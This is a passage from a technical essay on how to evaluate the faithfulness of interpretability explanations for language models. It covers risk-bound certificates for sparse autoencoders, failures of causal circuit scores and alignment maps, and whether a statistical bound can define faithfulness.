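GPT-2 Small's Theorem 1 certificates, by contrast, were close together at all six layers tested, from 0 to 10. Its exact-P certificates varied more because the penalty depends on the pool size. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that the advantage of late layers is not universal and depends on how the model and SAE were trained.

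### The inequality works for any two predictors

The certificate's first step is a lemma that holds for any predictors f and g:

R(f) ≤ R(g) + E| ℓ(f) − ℓ(g) |

Nothing here requires g to contain an SAE or any part of f.

As an invented example, suppose another company's language model has the same vocabulary as Llama and a risk of 5.6 bits, and that the two models' losses differ by 1.5 bits on an average sequence. The bound on Llama's risk is then 7.1 bits, slightly lower than the floor for the best SAE in the table. If a non-vacuous bound were enough for faithfulness, the other model would be a faithful representation of Llama, even though it would share none of Llama's weights and might have a different number of layers.

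Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal could fairly answer that their patched model has to run through Llama's own layers. But that constraint comes from how they build the patched model, and the size of the bound doesn't test it.

The lemma also makes the mismatch term unnecessary, because it applies directly to the original model and the version restricted to the pool. At layer 16, the restriction barely changes the patched model's average loss, so the floor would probably be close to 16.2 bits. The layer would then pass with roughly 3,300 sequences.

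The mismatch term can also make the certificate vacuous for a model that has hardly changed. In another test at layer 30, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every feature that occurred fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. The patched model's loss stayed at 6.21 bits. But 89% of inputs now needed a missing feature, and the certificate uses the worst case for each of them, so its floor rose to 22.1 bits. A vacuous certificate is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has damaged the predictions.

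The gap itself does not measure disagreement about wrong tokens. Suppose Llama always gives the correct token a probability of 30% and some wrong token 40%, while the patched model gives the correct token 30% and a different wrong token 40%. The gap is zero even though the two models never make the same top prediction.

Some disagreement also cancels within each sequence. The gap is between average losses over 32 tokens, so a better prediction of one token can offset a worse prediction of another.

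### Shuffled features and random tokens

Two control experiments help show what affects the certificate. In the first, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal shuffled the SAE's features, using one fixed permutation for all inputs. Each active feature's value went to another feature, so the decoder added up the wrong directions. The number of active features, their values and the size of the pool stayed the same.

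The gap widened substantially for all three models, so sparsity alone can't account for the certificates. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal caution that this doesn't show the features are interpretable, since a learned dictionary that nobody could read might be just as sensitive to shuffling. A dictionary of raw neurons would probably react the same way, because swapping the neurons' values would also scramble the activation.

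Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the second control in their February paper, feeding the models random tokens. The gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14 bits for Gemma and from 0.22 to 0.06 bits for GPT-2. Judged by the gap alone, the SAEs were more faithful on random tokens than on English. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal attribute the drop to the original and patched models both collapsing to uniform guessing, which made their predictions agree.

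The losses suggest a slightly different explanation. Patched Gemma's loss was 18.78 bits, worse than a uniform guesser's 17.97 and close to 18.97, the highest loss that smoothing allows. Both versions probably made definite predictions and gave almost no probability to the random token that came next. Their predictions could have differed widely without affecting the gap.

The full certificate was vacuous on random tokens, at 27.2 bits for Gemma and 25.2 for GPT-2. A perfect reconstruction would also have failed, because the original models did worse than uniform guessing on this text. The result correctly shows that the models can't predict noise, but it provides little information about the SAEs.

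### Comparisons with random baselines

Another way to check an evaluation is to run it on SAEs that have been prevented from learning properly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested three kinds. One had feature directions fixed at random values, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

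| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing score | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The SAE with near-random directions scored as well as the fully trained one.

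The same study measured the model's loss after patching, which is close to what the certificate uses. SAEs with fixed parts did modestly worse than trained ones. Those with near-random directions roughly matched fully trained SAEs of an older design, and sometimes beat them. The study did not compute risk certificates, but many of these SAEs would probably pass a threshold that allows a gap of several bits.

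"Near random" still allows considerable learning. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6. The fully trained SAEs were also significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at detecting concepts in 21, and at causal editing in 20. The authors describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

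In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on models with random weights and had another language model describe the features. In many settings, the descriptions predicted when a feature would be active about as well as they did for trained models. But the features in randomised models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

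The certificate would rule out this case, because a language model with random weights has a very high loss with or without patching. But as with random tokens, the certificate would fail because of the model's poor predictions, regardless of the SAE's quality.

Reconstruction measures have the advantage of being fairly stable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared four variants of one SAE design, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Two other widely used metrics got worse as training went on at some settings. But a stable metric can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of the features would look reliable if it gave repeatable results.

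Good reconstruction doesn't even determine which features are active. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. They also show that the active features are nearly determined if, among other conditions, features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. Researchers can measure this difference in direction on a trained SAE, so it could be required alongside a small gap.

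### Stricter tests

One possible repair is to use a stronger baseline than the uniform guesser. A common score, which Heap and colleagues also use, compares the increase in loss from patching with the increase from setting the layer's activations to zero. An SAE scores well if the increase from patching is only a small fraction of the increase from zeroing.

This baseline may be no stricter for the SAEs discussed here. They reconstruct the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed so far from one layer to the next. Zeroing the stream at every position erases all information about the text, so the model makes the same prediction in every context, and that prediction could easily be worse than a uniform guess.

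A better choice would be a guesser that knows how common each token is but ignores the context. If its loss were 11 bits, again an invented figure, the limit on Llama's gap would fall from 5.8 to about 2.9 bits. Layer 20 would fail, but layers 24, 28 and 30 could still pass with enough data.

A stricter option is to require the gap to be clearly smaller than that of an SAE with the same size and sparsity but random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends its baselines for this kind of comparison. Unlike a comparison with a guesser, this comparison would show whether learning the directions made any difference.

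Another fix is to bound how much the outputs disagree instead of the model's risk. Bazinet and colleagues state that an absolute difference in losses is not itself a disagreement between outputs. Their bound for classifiers counts how often the top predictions differ, and doesn't need the correct answers. If the 67% agreement at layer 30 came from 10,000 sequences, Hoeffding's inequality would certify agreement of at least 65.8%. At layer 20 it would certify only 35%. Someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough, but these percentages are much easier to judge than a bound of 12.5 bits.

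Comparing top predictions is a crude way to measure disagreement between language models, because two nearly tied tokens can swap places when their probabilities barely change. Bazinet and colleagues, for some losses, use a measure of another kind, which adds up the differences between the two models' probabilities for every token. This would detect the invented case in which 40% of the probability moved from one wrong token to another. But a second language model trained to imitate Llama closely would pass under either measure, regardless of its internal steps.

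Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal reply to such concerns by limiting their claim. They say that faithfulness here means only "risk-level behavioral fidelity".

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that an unrelated language model could pass, since two models with similar losses are similar at the level of risk. But it doesn't justify the threshold, because layer 20 still passes even though patching it raises the risk itself from 5.3 to 8.7 bits. A direct limit on that increase would be stricter, although someone would have to choose the limit. Based on the measured losses, a limit of one bit would rule out every layer in the table except layer 30.

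## Do causal scores identify the right mechanism any better?

Causal tests are the main alternative to risk bounds, but recent work has found two problems with them. Their scores can fail to rank a better explanation above a worse one, and an explanation can get a perfect score while getting the mechanism wrong.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

To test a circuit, researchers leave the signals on its connections unchanged and replace those on all other connections. The replacements may be signals recorded on another prompt (resampling), average signals, or zeros. The circuit's faithfulness score measures how close the outputs stay to those of the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether the higher-scoring of two circuits is the better one. It compares only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would normally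 do better.

Each circuit received two numbers. F, the faithfulness score, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the intact model's output probabilities and the circuit's, on 100 validation prompts. Q is the rate at which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. (On one task, which involves comparing years, Q is the rate of correct answers instead.) The score misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

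Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B)

Geng and colleagues studied the score without relying on any search method by taking circuits that earlier researchers had identified and swapping some of their connections for others. On four tasks for pretrained language models, the score with resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits. With zeros, the rate on the year-comparison task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the Q of the circuit the score favored was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

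They then compared circuits that four automated methods found on the same tasks. Each loss in the table is the average difference in Q within the misranked pairs.

| Method | How it selects connections | Misranked, resampling | Loss in points | Misranked, zeros | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | Estimates each effect from a gradient | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over several steps | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
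| ACDC | Patches connections and prunes the weak ones | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

The misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling are less alarming than they look. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one or two points is only one or two prompts, and Geng and colleagues counted a pair as misranked however small the gap. F and Q also measure different things, so they will sometimes rank nearly equal circuits differently. The large losses under zero replacement are much harder to attribute to chance.

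Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Replacing signals can make the remaining components compute on unusual inputs, a problem Redwood Research warned about when using zeros or averages as replacements. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacements, rather than because it matches what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 misrankings that appeared on both sets of prompts and involved a loss of at least half a point. They restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the wrong preference on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough. The search tried up to 50 sets per case, so luck may explain a few reversals, but probably not most, because each also had to work on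 held-out prompts. The result supports context distortion as a cause, but it does not provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

Q measures behavioural agreement, and it is also subject to context distortion because it replaces signals outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues accept that they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to identify the mechanism. Using Q to identify the mechanism would mean rejecting the known circuit in one of their semi-synthetic models, whose mechanisms are known. That circuit agrees with the model on 97.8% of answers, while equally large circuits found by EAP-IG average 100%.

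Another of these models provides better evidence against zero replacement. The causal score misranked 71.7% of the pairs of the known circuit and an altered one, with an average loss of 61 points. The known circuit's Q is 99.9%, so in pairs with such large losses the score must have preferred the altered circuit, which is the wrong mechanism.

### Many explanations with a perfect score

A score that ranks explanations badly could still be useful if only the right explanation could get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was the case on a network small enough to try every possibility. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

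They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they went through the units layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each unit's activations. More than one gate often fits the same unit. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes "or" if we count everything above 0 as "true", and "and" if we count only 2 as "true". On average, each subnetwork had 536 consistent sets of gate labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

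They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that behaved like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So interventional results, like observations, can be consistent with several explanations.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for labelled subnetworks and from 8 to 3,700 for perfect alignments. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest explanation still left more than one candidate.

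Some of these explanations place the same algorithm in different units, so the counts overstate how many different algorithms fit. Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that does this well enough, but a perfect score alone isn't enough to tell which algorithm the network runs.

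### Alignment maps that do the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often recode a layer's activations with a reversible function called an alignment map. They then intervene by swapping one of the recoded values and converting the result back into activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated this map can be. Sutter and colleagues show that without a limit, and under conditions they consider reasonable, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it.

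The small three-input network shows how this can happen. In the wrong explanation, v records whether b and c differ, while the network's u records whether a and b differ. Suppose the layer that holds u and c also carries a copy of a that no later layer reads. We can recode the layer by replacing u with

v = 1 if an odd number of a, c and u are 1, and 0 otherwise

On every ordinary input, v is 1 exactly when b and c differ, as the explanation requires. The recoding is reversible because a, c and v together determine u. If we replace v with its value from another input and convert back to u, the network's comparison of u with c always gives the same result as comparing v with a.

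The wrong explanation scored 50% when we aligned v directly with u. With this map, it passes all 64 swaps, but the network still never compares b with c. The alignment map supplies the missing computation, using a copy of a that the network does not use.

The general proof builds a map of this kind for each layer that contains one of the algorithm's variables:

1. Give every activation that can reach the layer before anyone intervenes there a code in which each single number identifies the whole activation. This is possible if the inputs are countable, because there are more real numbers than activations to label.
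2. Assign one of these numbers to each variable. The number identifies the whole activation, so one can read the variable's value from it. A spare number preserves the information that later layers need.
3. A swap usually produces a combination of numbers that has no activation yet. Assign it one from which the rest of the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The proof requires every layer to preserve all the information about the input, and every answer to be reachable from every layer. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons in a suitable order. The original small network doesn't meet the first condition, because "or" and "and" together don't record which of a and b was 1. So no map could use those two units and c to recover whether b and c differ. Adding the copy of a restored the missing information.

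Theorems about unlimited maps might not matter in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real data. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task was to complete sentences about two people. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was close to perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They measured accuracy on held-out examples, so the high scores weren't simply the result of testing the maps on their training data.

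One defence is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. Linear maps would also rule out the trick in the small network, because whether a count is odd is not a linear function of the values. But some networks seem to encode information non-linearly, and a linear test could miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

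Another defence is to change the test data. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the flexible maps scored poorly. This suggests that they had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for word order.

### Testing the metrics on known systems

A direct way to test a causal score is to apply it to systems whose correct explanation is already known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this for more than thirty metrics in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. Their ten simulated systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, an early microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. They paired each system with an accepted explanation, aligned the two by hand, and then introduced faults.

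Causal metrics separated the valid explanations from the faulty ones most reliably, while metrics based on matching outputs, information content or sensitivity to inputs did not do so consistently. But one causal metric, interchange intervention accuracy, detected only two of six deliberately subtle faults. It compares only final outputs, so it can miss an error in an intermediate variable. It also doesn't intervene on the parts of the system that the explanation omits, so it doesn't test the implicit claim that those parts don't matter.

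Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error. It measures the average discrepancy between the explanation's variables and the translated state of the system under interventions on one or more variables. Some interventions also add noise to the parts of the system that the explanation omits, and the error rises if this noise changes a variable that should be unaffected according to the explanation. This metric detected all six faults, while a version without the added noise missed two.

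About 30 interventions were often enough to find an error, but rare errors take more. In one test, a transformer ranked the items in a sequence, and the faulty explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens once in 15 inputs for a sequence of 15 items. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the sequence length, as expected from the error's rarity, and did not otherwise depend on the transformer's size.

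These results support causal testing, but the researchers supplied sensible alignments in advance. Each low-level variable could belong to at most one variable in the explanation, which makes it harder to rig an alignment. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough map might still pass the test.

### Circuits that change with the data and the task

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change with the examples used to find them. Anani and colleagues' certificates address the same problem. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard computed each connection's exact causal effect on single inputs and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a faster gradient-based method, it was often larger than the mean.

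They then made 100 new versions of each dataset by drawing examples from it with replacement, and repeated the search on each. To measure the overlap between two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. New datasets of the same kind gave a higher overlap of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

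Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the year-comparison task, two versions of one method produced different circuits for a Llama model with a billion parameters. One version summed each connection's scores over the inputs and used average signals as replacements, while the other took the median score and used signals from altered prompts. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections, and the reported overlap implies that they shared only three, but their error rates were nearly the same, at 19% and 20%.

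More data may remove instability that comes from a small sample, but even unlimited data cannot distinguish between circuits that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that we cannot tell which problem we have from unstable results alone. The two nearly separate circuits could both be good answers, or they could both be poor estimates.

A circuit can also fail after a small change to the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of four tasks, for example by using passive sentences or mentioning three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on another version of the same task. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. They counted a transfer as a failure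 only when the drop was larger than their estimate of sampling noise.

One of the larger drops in faithfulness was on a task where a model has to recall which object is in which box. The faithfulness score is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

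A circuit can also score well by combining different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with simple addition and searched for a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, worse than a circuit with everything replaced, and the circuit found on the boxes alone scored only 0.12 on addition. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. So a high score does not show that the model handles all the inputs in the same way.

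### Finding the inputs where an explanation holds

If an explanation works only for some inputs, an average score doesn't show which ones. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a method for finding them. They treat each correctly answered input as a point on a graph and join two points if interchange interventions between them give the predicted result in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined, and train a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to it.

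In their first example, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small computes "(p and q) or r". One internal site seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 78%. The graph showed two groups of inputs, one where "p and q" was always false, so the answer depended only on r, and one where "p and q" was always true. This suggested that the site held only part of the computation. Li and colleagues added "p and q" to the explanation as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. They eventually recovered the steps the network used and could distinguish them from "(p or r) and (q or r)", which gives the same answers.

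They also tested the idea that a Gemma model retrieves facts from a list by their position. Only 24% of the pairs were joined. The explanation worked for the first three positions and the last, and mostly failed for the six in between. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features could select new inputs on which 98% of the interventions worked. Identifying these inputs is more useful than reporting a single middling score because it shows where the explanation applies.

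But a group can also score well for a trivial reason. In a third example, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the part of a Llama model's activations that represents a city's language. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of one Spanish-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues take the groups as a sign that the representation captures a few broad clusters rather than language in general. A group can support an explanation of a variable only if that variable differs among the group's inputs.

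The method also needs a candidate explanation to start from. Most tests so far have involved explanations with only one variable, and the groups may be smaller or less clear in larger explanations.

### Which failures a confidence interval would catch

The kind of confidence interval Asiaee recommends would help with the close rankings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. With Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 18,400 prompts to estimate a difference in Q to within two points at 95% confidence. Betting intervals would need fewer, but with 100 prompts many of the pairs would probably be undecided. Someone choosing between two such circuits would then know that there was too little evidence to rank them.

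An interval could also protect against a lucky choice of inputs. Li and colleagues' groups consist of inputs on which the explanation has already worked, so scores on those groups will tend to be too high. Testing new inputs that the classifier assigns to the same group corrects for this. When circuits are unstable, the interval for a finished circuit's score can be very narrow even though another sample would have produced a different circuit. To detect this instability, researchers have to repeat the search and report how much the circuits overlap.

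More data would not reveal a badly chosen estimand. If a flexible alignment map passed all 1,000 fresh tests on a network with random weights, we could correctly certify an accuracy above 99.7% with 95% confidence, even though the network could not do the task. A larger sample would also make us more certain that an altered circuit scores higher than the known one under zero replacement, or that a circuit with two mechanisms scores 0.92 on addition. It could also certify a high score for swaps among Spanish-speaking cities, from which we learn almost nothing about how the model represents language.

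Researchers found the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 in the box task, and the failure of the flexible maps on new names, by changing the test. A larger sample of the same questions would not have revealed either.

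## Can a bound define faithfulness, or only give evidence of it?

In the strong form of the proposal, a faithful explanation is defined as one with a good enough bound, so no other fact could show that it is unfaithful. In the weak form, the bound is only evidence of faithfulness, which is defined in some other way. Physicists and psychologists have argued about definitions like the strong one since the 1920s, and much of what they said applies here.

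### Defining a property by how we measure it

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman (1927) argued that we know what length is once we know how to measure it. A concept, he wrote, is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Philosophers call this an operational definition. Bridgman had produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and he had to devise new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), it is no surprise that he came to distrust concepts that nobody could measure. His model was Einstein, who had asked how an observer would establish that two distant events happened at the same time, and found that whether they did depends on the observer's motion.

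Defining faithfulness by a non-vacuous bound has the same form. The operations are drawing a sample, measuring the losses, adding the allowances for sampling error, and comparing the total with the loss from guessing.

The standard objection to defining faithfulness by a bound is that if a measurement defines a concept, there is no point in asking whether the measurement is valid. But people do ask this about risk certificates. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared their sparse-autoencoder (SAE) certificate with the patched model's accuracy on reasoning tests, and reported that the certificate tracks practical fidelity. This result is informative only if practical fidelity is something other than the certificate.

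Bridgman also required the set of operations to be unique, because two sets would define two concepts. He accepted one name for both if their results agreed wherever both applied. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would then have endlessly many concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman later admitted that his slogan went too far when taken out of context.

Psychologists developed an alternative. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) consider a researcher who defines an animal's hunger as the time since its last meal. Anyone who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will reject this definition, because two animals that ate at the same time may have used different amounts of energy since. Hunger in this sense is what Cronbach and Meehl call a construct, an attribute that we know through its effects and that no single measurement defines.

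To validate a test of a construct, researchers work out what else should be true if the test measures it. Suppose scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The correlation is enough if we only want to predict sweating, but to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, we have to rule out alternatives, such as that it measures academic ambition. If it measures ambition, a threat to the students' finances should give different results from a threat to their grades.

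Faithfulness seems to be a construct in this sense. We expect a faithful explanation to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and also what happens when somebody swaps an internal value or separates two features that usually occur together. A bound on disagreement covers only the outputs on new inputs. As other tests improve, we may also come to trust them over the bound. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings matched how hot things felt, and now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

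They add that validation requires some agreement about the construct. If one psychologist includes repressed hostility in aggression and another counts only open assault, the same evidence can convince the first that a test measures aggression and the second that it doesn't. Similarly, someone who wants an explanation to match the lender's decisions will accept the district rule, and someone who wants it to give the lender's reasons will reject it, although both accept the same bound.

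### One explanation, several verdicts

The main argument against the strong claim is that the verdict depends on things outside the explanation. With 5,008 sequences and 95% confidence, the exact-P certificate for Llama-3-8B is 16.46 bits, just below the uniform guesser's 16.97. If we reduce the permitted failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million and change nothing else, the formula gives 17.09 bits, and the certificate is vacuous. Under the strong claim, the same SAE reconstruction would therefore be faithful at the first confidence level but not at the second.

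Smoothing has a similar effect. If the predictions were mixed with 1% uniform guessing instead of 50%, the range of possible losses would widen from 17.0 to 23.6 bits, and the allowances for sampling error would grow from 9.3 to 12.9 bits. The patched model's measured loss would fall by at most one bit, from 6.2 to 5.2. The total would therefore exceed 18 bits even if the reconstruction-loss gap disappeared, while the guesser's loss would stay the same.

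Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also measured how the certificate changes with the amount of calibration text, the text they use to collect the pool of permitted features. They built four pools for Llama and tested each on the same 10,000 sequences. The certificates are in bits.

| Calibration tokens | Share of dictionary in the pool | Inputs that need a feature outside the pool | Theorem 1 | Exact-P extension |
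| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28 million | 97.75% | 24.7% | 12.1 | 26.1 |
| 0.56 million | 98.99% | 6.7% | 9.0 | 19.1 |
| 1.12 million | 99.48% | 1.8% | 8.2 | 15.8 |
| 2.24 million | 99.72% | 0.3% | 7.9 | 13.7 |

The exact-P certificate is vacuous for the two smaller pools and non-vacuous for the two larger ones, yet the patched model's loss stayed at about 6.21 bits and the gap at about 0.92. The penalty for the number of possible pools accounts for 8.2 bits of the 12.3-bit fall from the first row to the last, and the mismatch term accounts for the other 4.1.

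Nagarajan suggests that a loose bound can still be informative if it rises and falls with the quantity it bounds. The exact-P certificate does badly by this standard because it nearly halved while the behaviour it is supposed to reflect hardly changed.

A defender could reply that the explanation did change, because the pool is part of it. The smallest pool leaves out about 2,950 features, and the largest leaves out only 372. This is a fair point, so the four rows are not quite four results for the same explanation. But they all use the same SAE, and the restricted models predict about equally well.

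Comparing the two certificates within the first row avoids this complication. The pool, the SAE and the test sequences are identical, but Theorem 1 gives 12.1 bits and the exact-P extension gives 26.1. Both bounds are valid and differ only in the penalty for the choice of pool. Under Bridgman's rule, the two bounds would define two concepts, which could not both be called "faithfulness" because their results conflict where both apply.

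Bridgman's example of simultaneity suggests a better defence. Whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer, and physicists don't conclude that simultaneity is only evidence of something else. Faithfulness may be relative too. This seems right for the distribution of inputs, since an explanation can be faithful for one population and not for another. It is much less convincing for sample size, which describes only how much data somebody has examined. Two observers in relative motion can disagree about simultaneity and both be right, but when a small sample gives a vacuous bound and a large one doesn't, we prefer the bound from the large sample.

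The strong claim also makes the confidence level hard to understand. Suppose the bound fails because the sample is unusually easy, so that the certificate is below the guesser's loss even though the original model's true risk is above it. Under the strong claim, the reconstruction is still faithful. Anyone who calls this a mistake assumes that there is a fact about the model which the bound was meant to reveal.

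### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, whereas a test of whether a bound is vacuous gives a yes or a no. They understand faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and find no consistent formal definition in the literature. Researchers often use a counterexample to show that a method is unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive because any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere. They would rather know when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, and the answer may vary between models, tasks or regions of the input space.

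They ask for criteria that measure both how faithful an explanation is and how likely it is to be faithful. A confidence interval separates the degree of faithfulness from our certainty about it. For example, we may be 99% confident that an explanation agrees with the model on at least 95% of inputs. A test of whether a bound is non-vacuous combines the two, so an explanation may fail because it is poor or because the sample is small.

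Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that a network's learned internal structure contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, and that a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this ideal. Their definition refers to a distribution of inputs, but not to a sample size, a confidence level or a guesser. One may doubt that every network has a single ideal explanation, but if a network does have one, a bound can only help us find out how close a proposed explanation is to it.

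### What is left with unlimited data

The best repair is to define faithfulness by the bound's limit as the sample size goes to infinity. The verdict then doesn't depend on the sample size or on luck. For the four calibration pools, the limits are about 11.3, 8.3, 7.4 and 7.2 bits, so all four pass, and Theorem 1 and the exact-P extension give the same result.

But the repair also removes the effect of code length, the only part of the bound that reflected the explanation's structure. For a fixed explanation, the Occam penalty shrinks to zero as the sample grows, because the code length stays the same while the number of samples it is divided by increases. For a 10,000-bit code, the penalty falls from 0.59 with 10,000 samples to 0.006 with 100 million.

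The penalty in the PAC-Bayes bound also vanishes as the data grow if the prior and the final distribution over weights are fixed and the divergence between them is finite. Only the average risk is left. The penalty can remain if we choose longer explanations as the data grow, but then the bound is no longer about a single explanation.

If the model's own outputs serve as the labels, only ordinary behavioural faithfulness remains, which can be defined without a bound. For the SAE certificate, the remaining terms are the patched model's risk, the gap (its average difference in loss from the original model) and the mismatch term. The inequality does not need the mismatch term, and dropping it leaves the risk and the gap.

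Inferring a model's reasons from an explanation that agrees with its predictions requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They find that many tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption, without necessarily endorsing it. The two mirrored explanations of the small three-input network are a counterexample, since they agree on every input but only one performs its operations in the same order as the network.

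One could keep the penalty by agreeing on a standard sample size. Suppose an explanation has a 5,000-bit code and never disagrees with a model on a balanced yes/no task. At 95% confidence, its bound is 0.42 with a standard of 10,000 inputs, which passes, and 0.59 with a standard of 5,000, which fails. The standard sets how much accuracy can be traded for brevity, and nothing about the model favours one rate over another. If we want faithful explanations to be short, a separate limit on length is clearer.

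With enough interventions, the confidence interval around a causal score shrinks to the score's true average. That average still depends on what happens inside the model, but here too the bound is no longer needed once the average is known.

The argument doesn't apply to compact proofs, because they don't use a sample and so have no sampling penalty that more data could remove. But the accuracy bound they prove still depends on how much computation we allow and how skilfully somebody writes the proof. With unlimited computation, we could try every input and wouldn't need an explanation.

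### Is a non-vacuous bound necessary?

A more modest proposal is that a non-vacuous bound is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Any explanation without such a bound would then count as unfaithful, and the rest would need further tests.

This is too strong as well, because a bound can be vacuous for reasons unrelated to how good the explanation is, such as its length. A complicated model may have no short faithful explanation, and a long one can get a vacuous Occam bound even if it is exact. A held-out test solves this problem.

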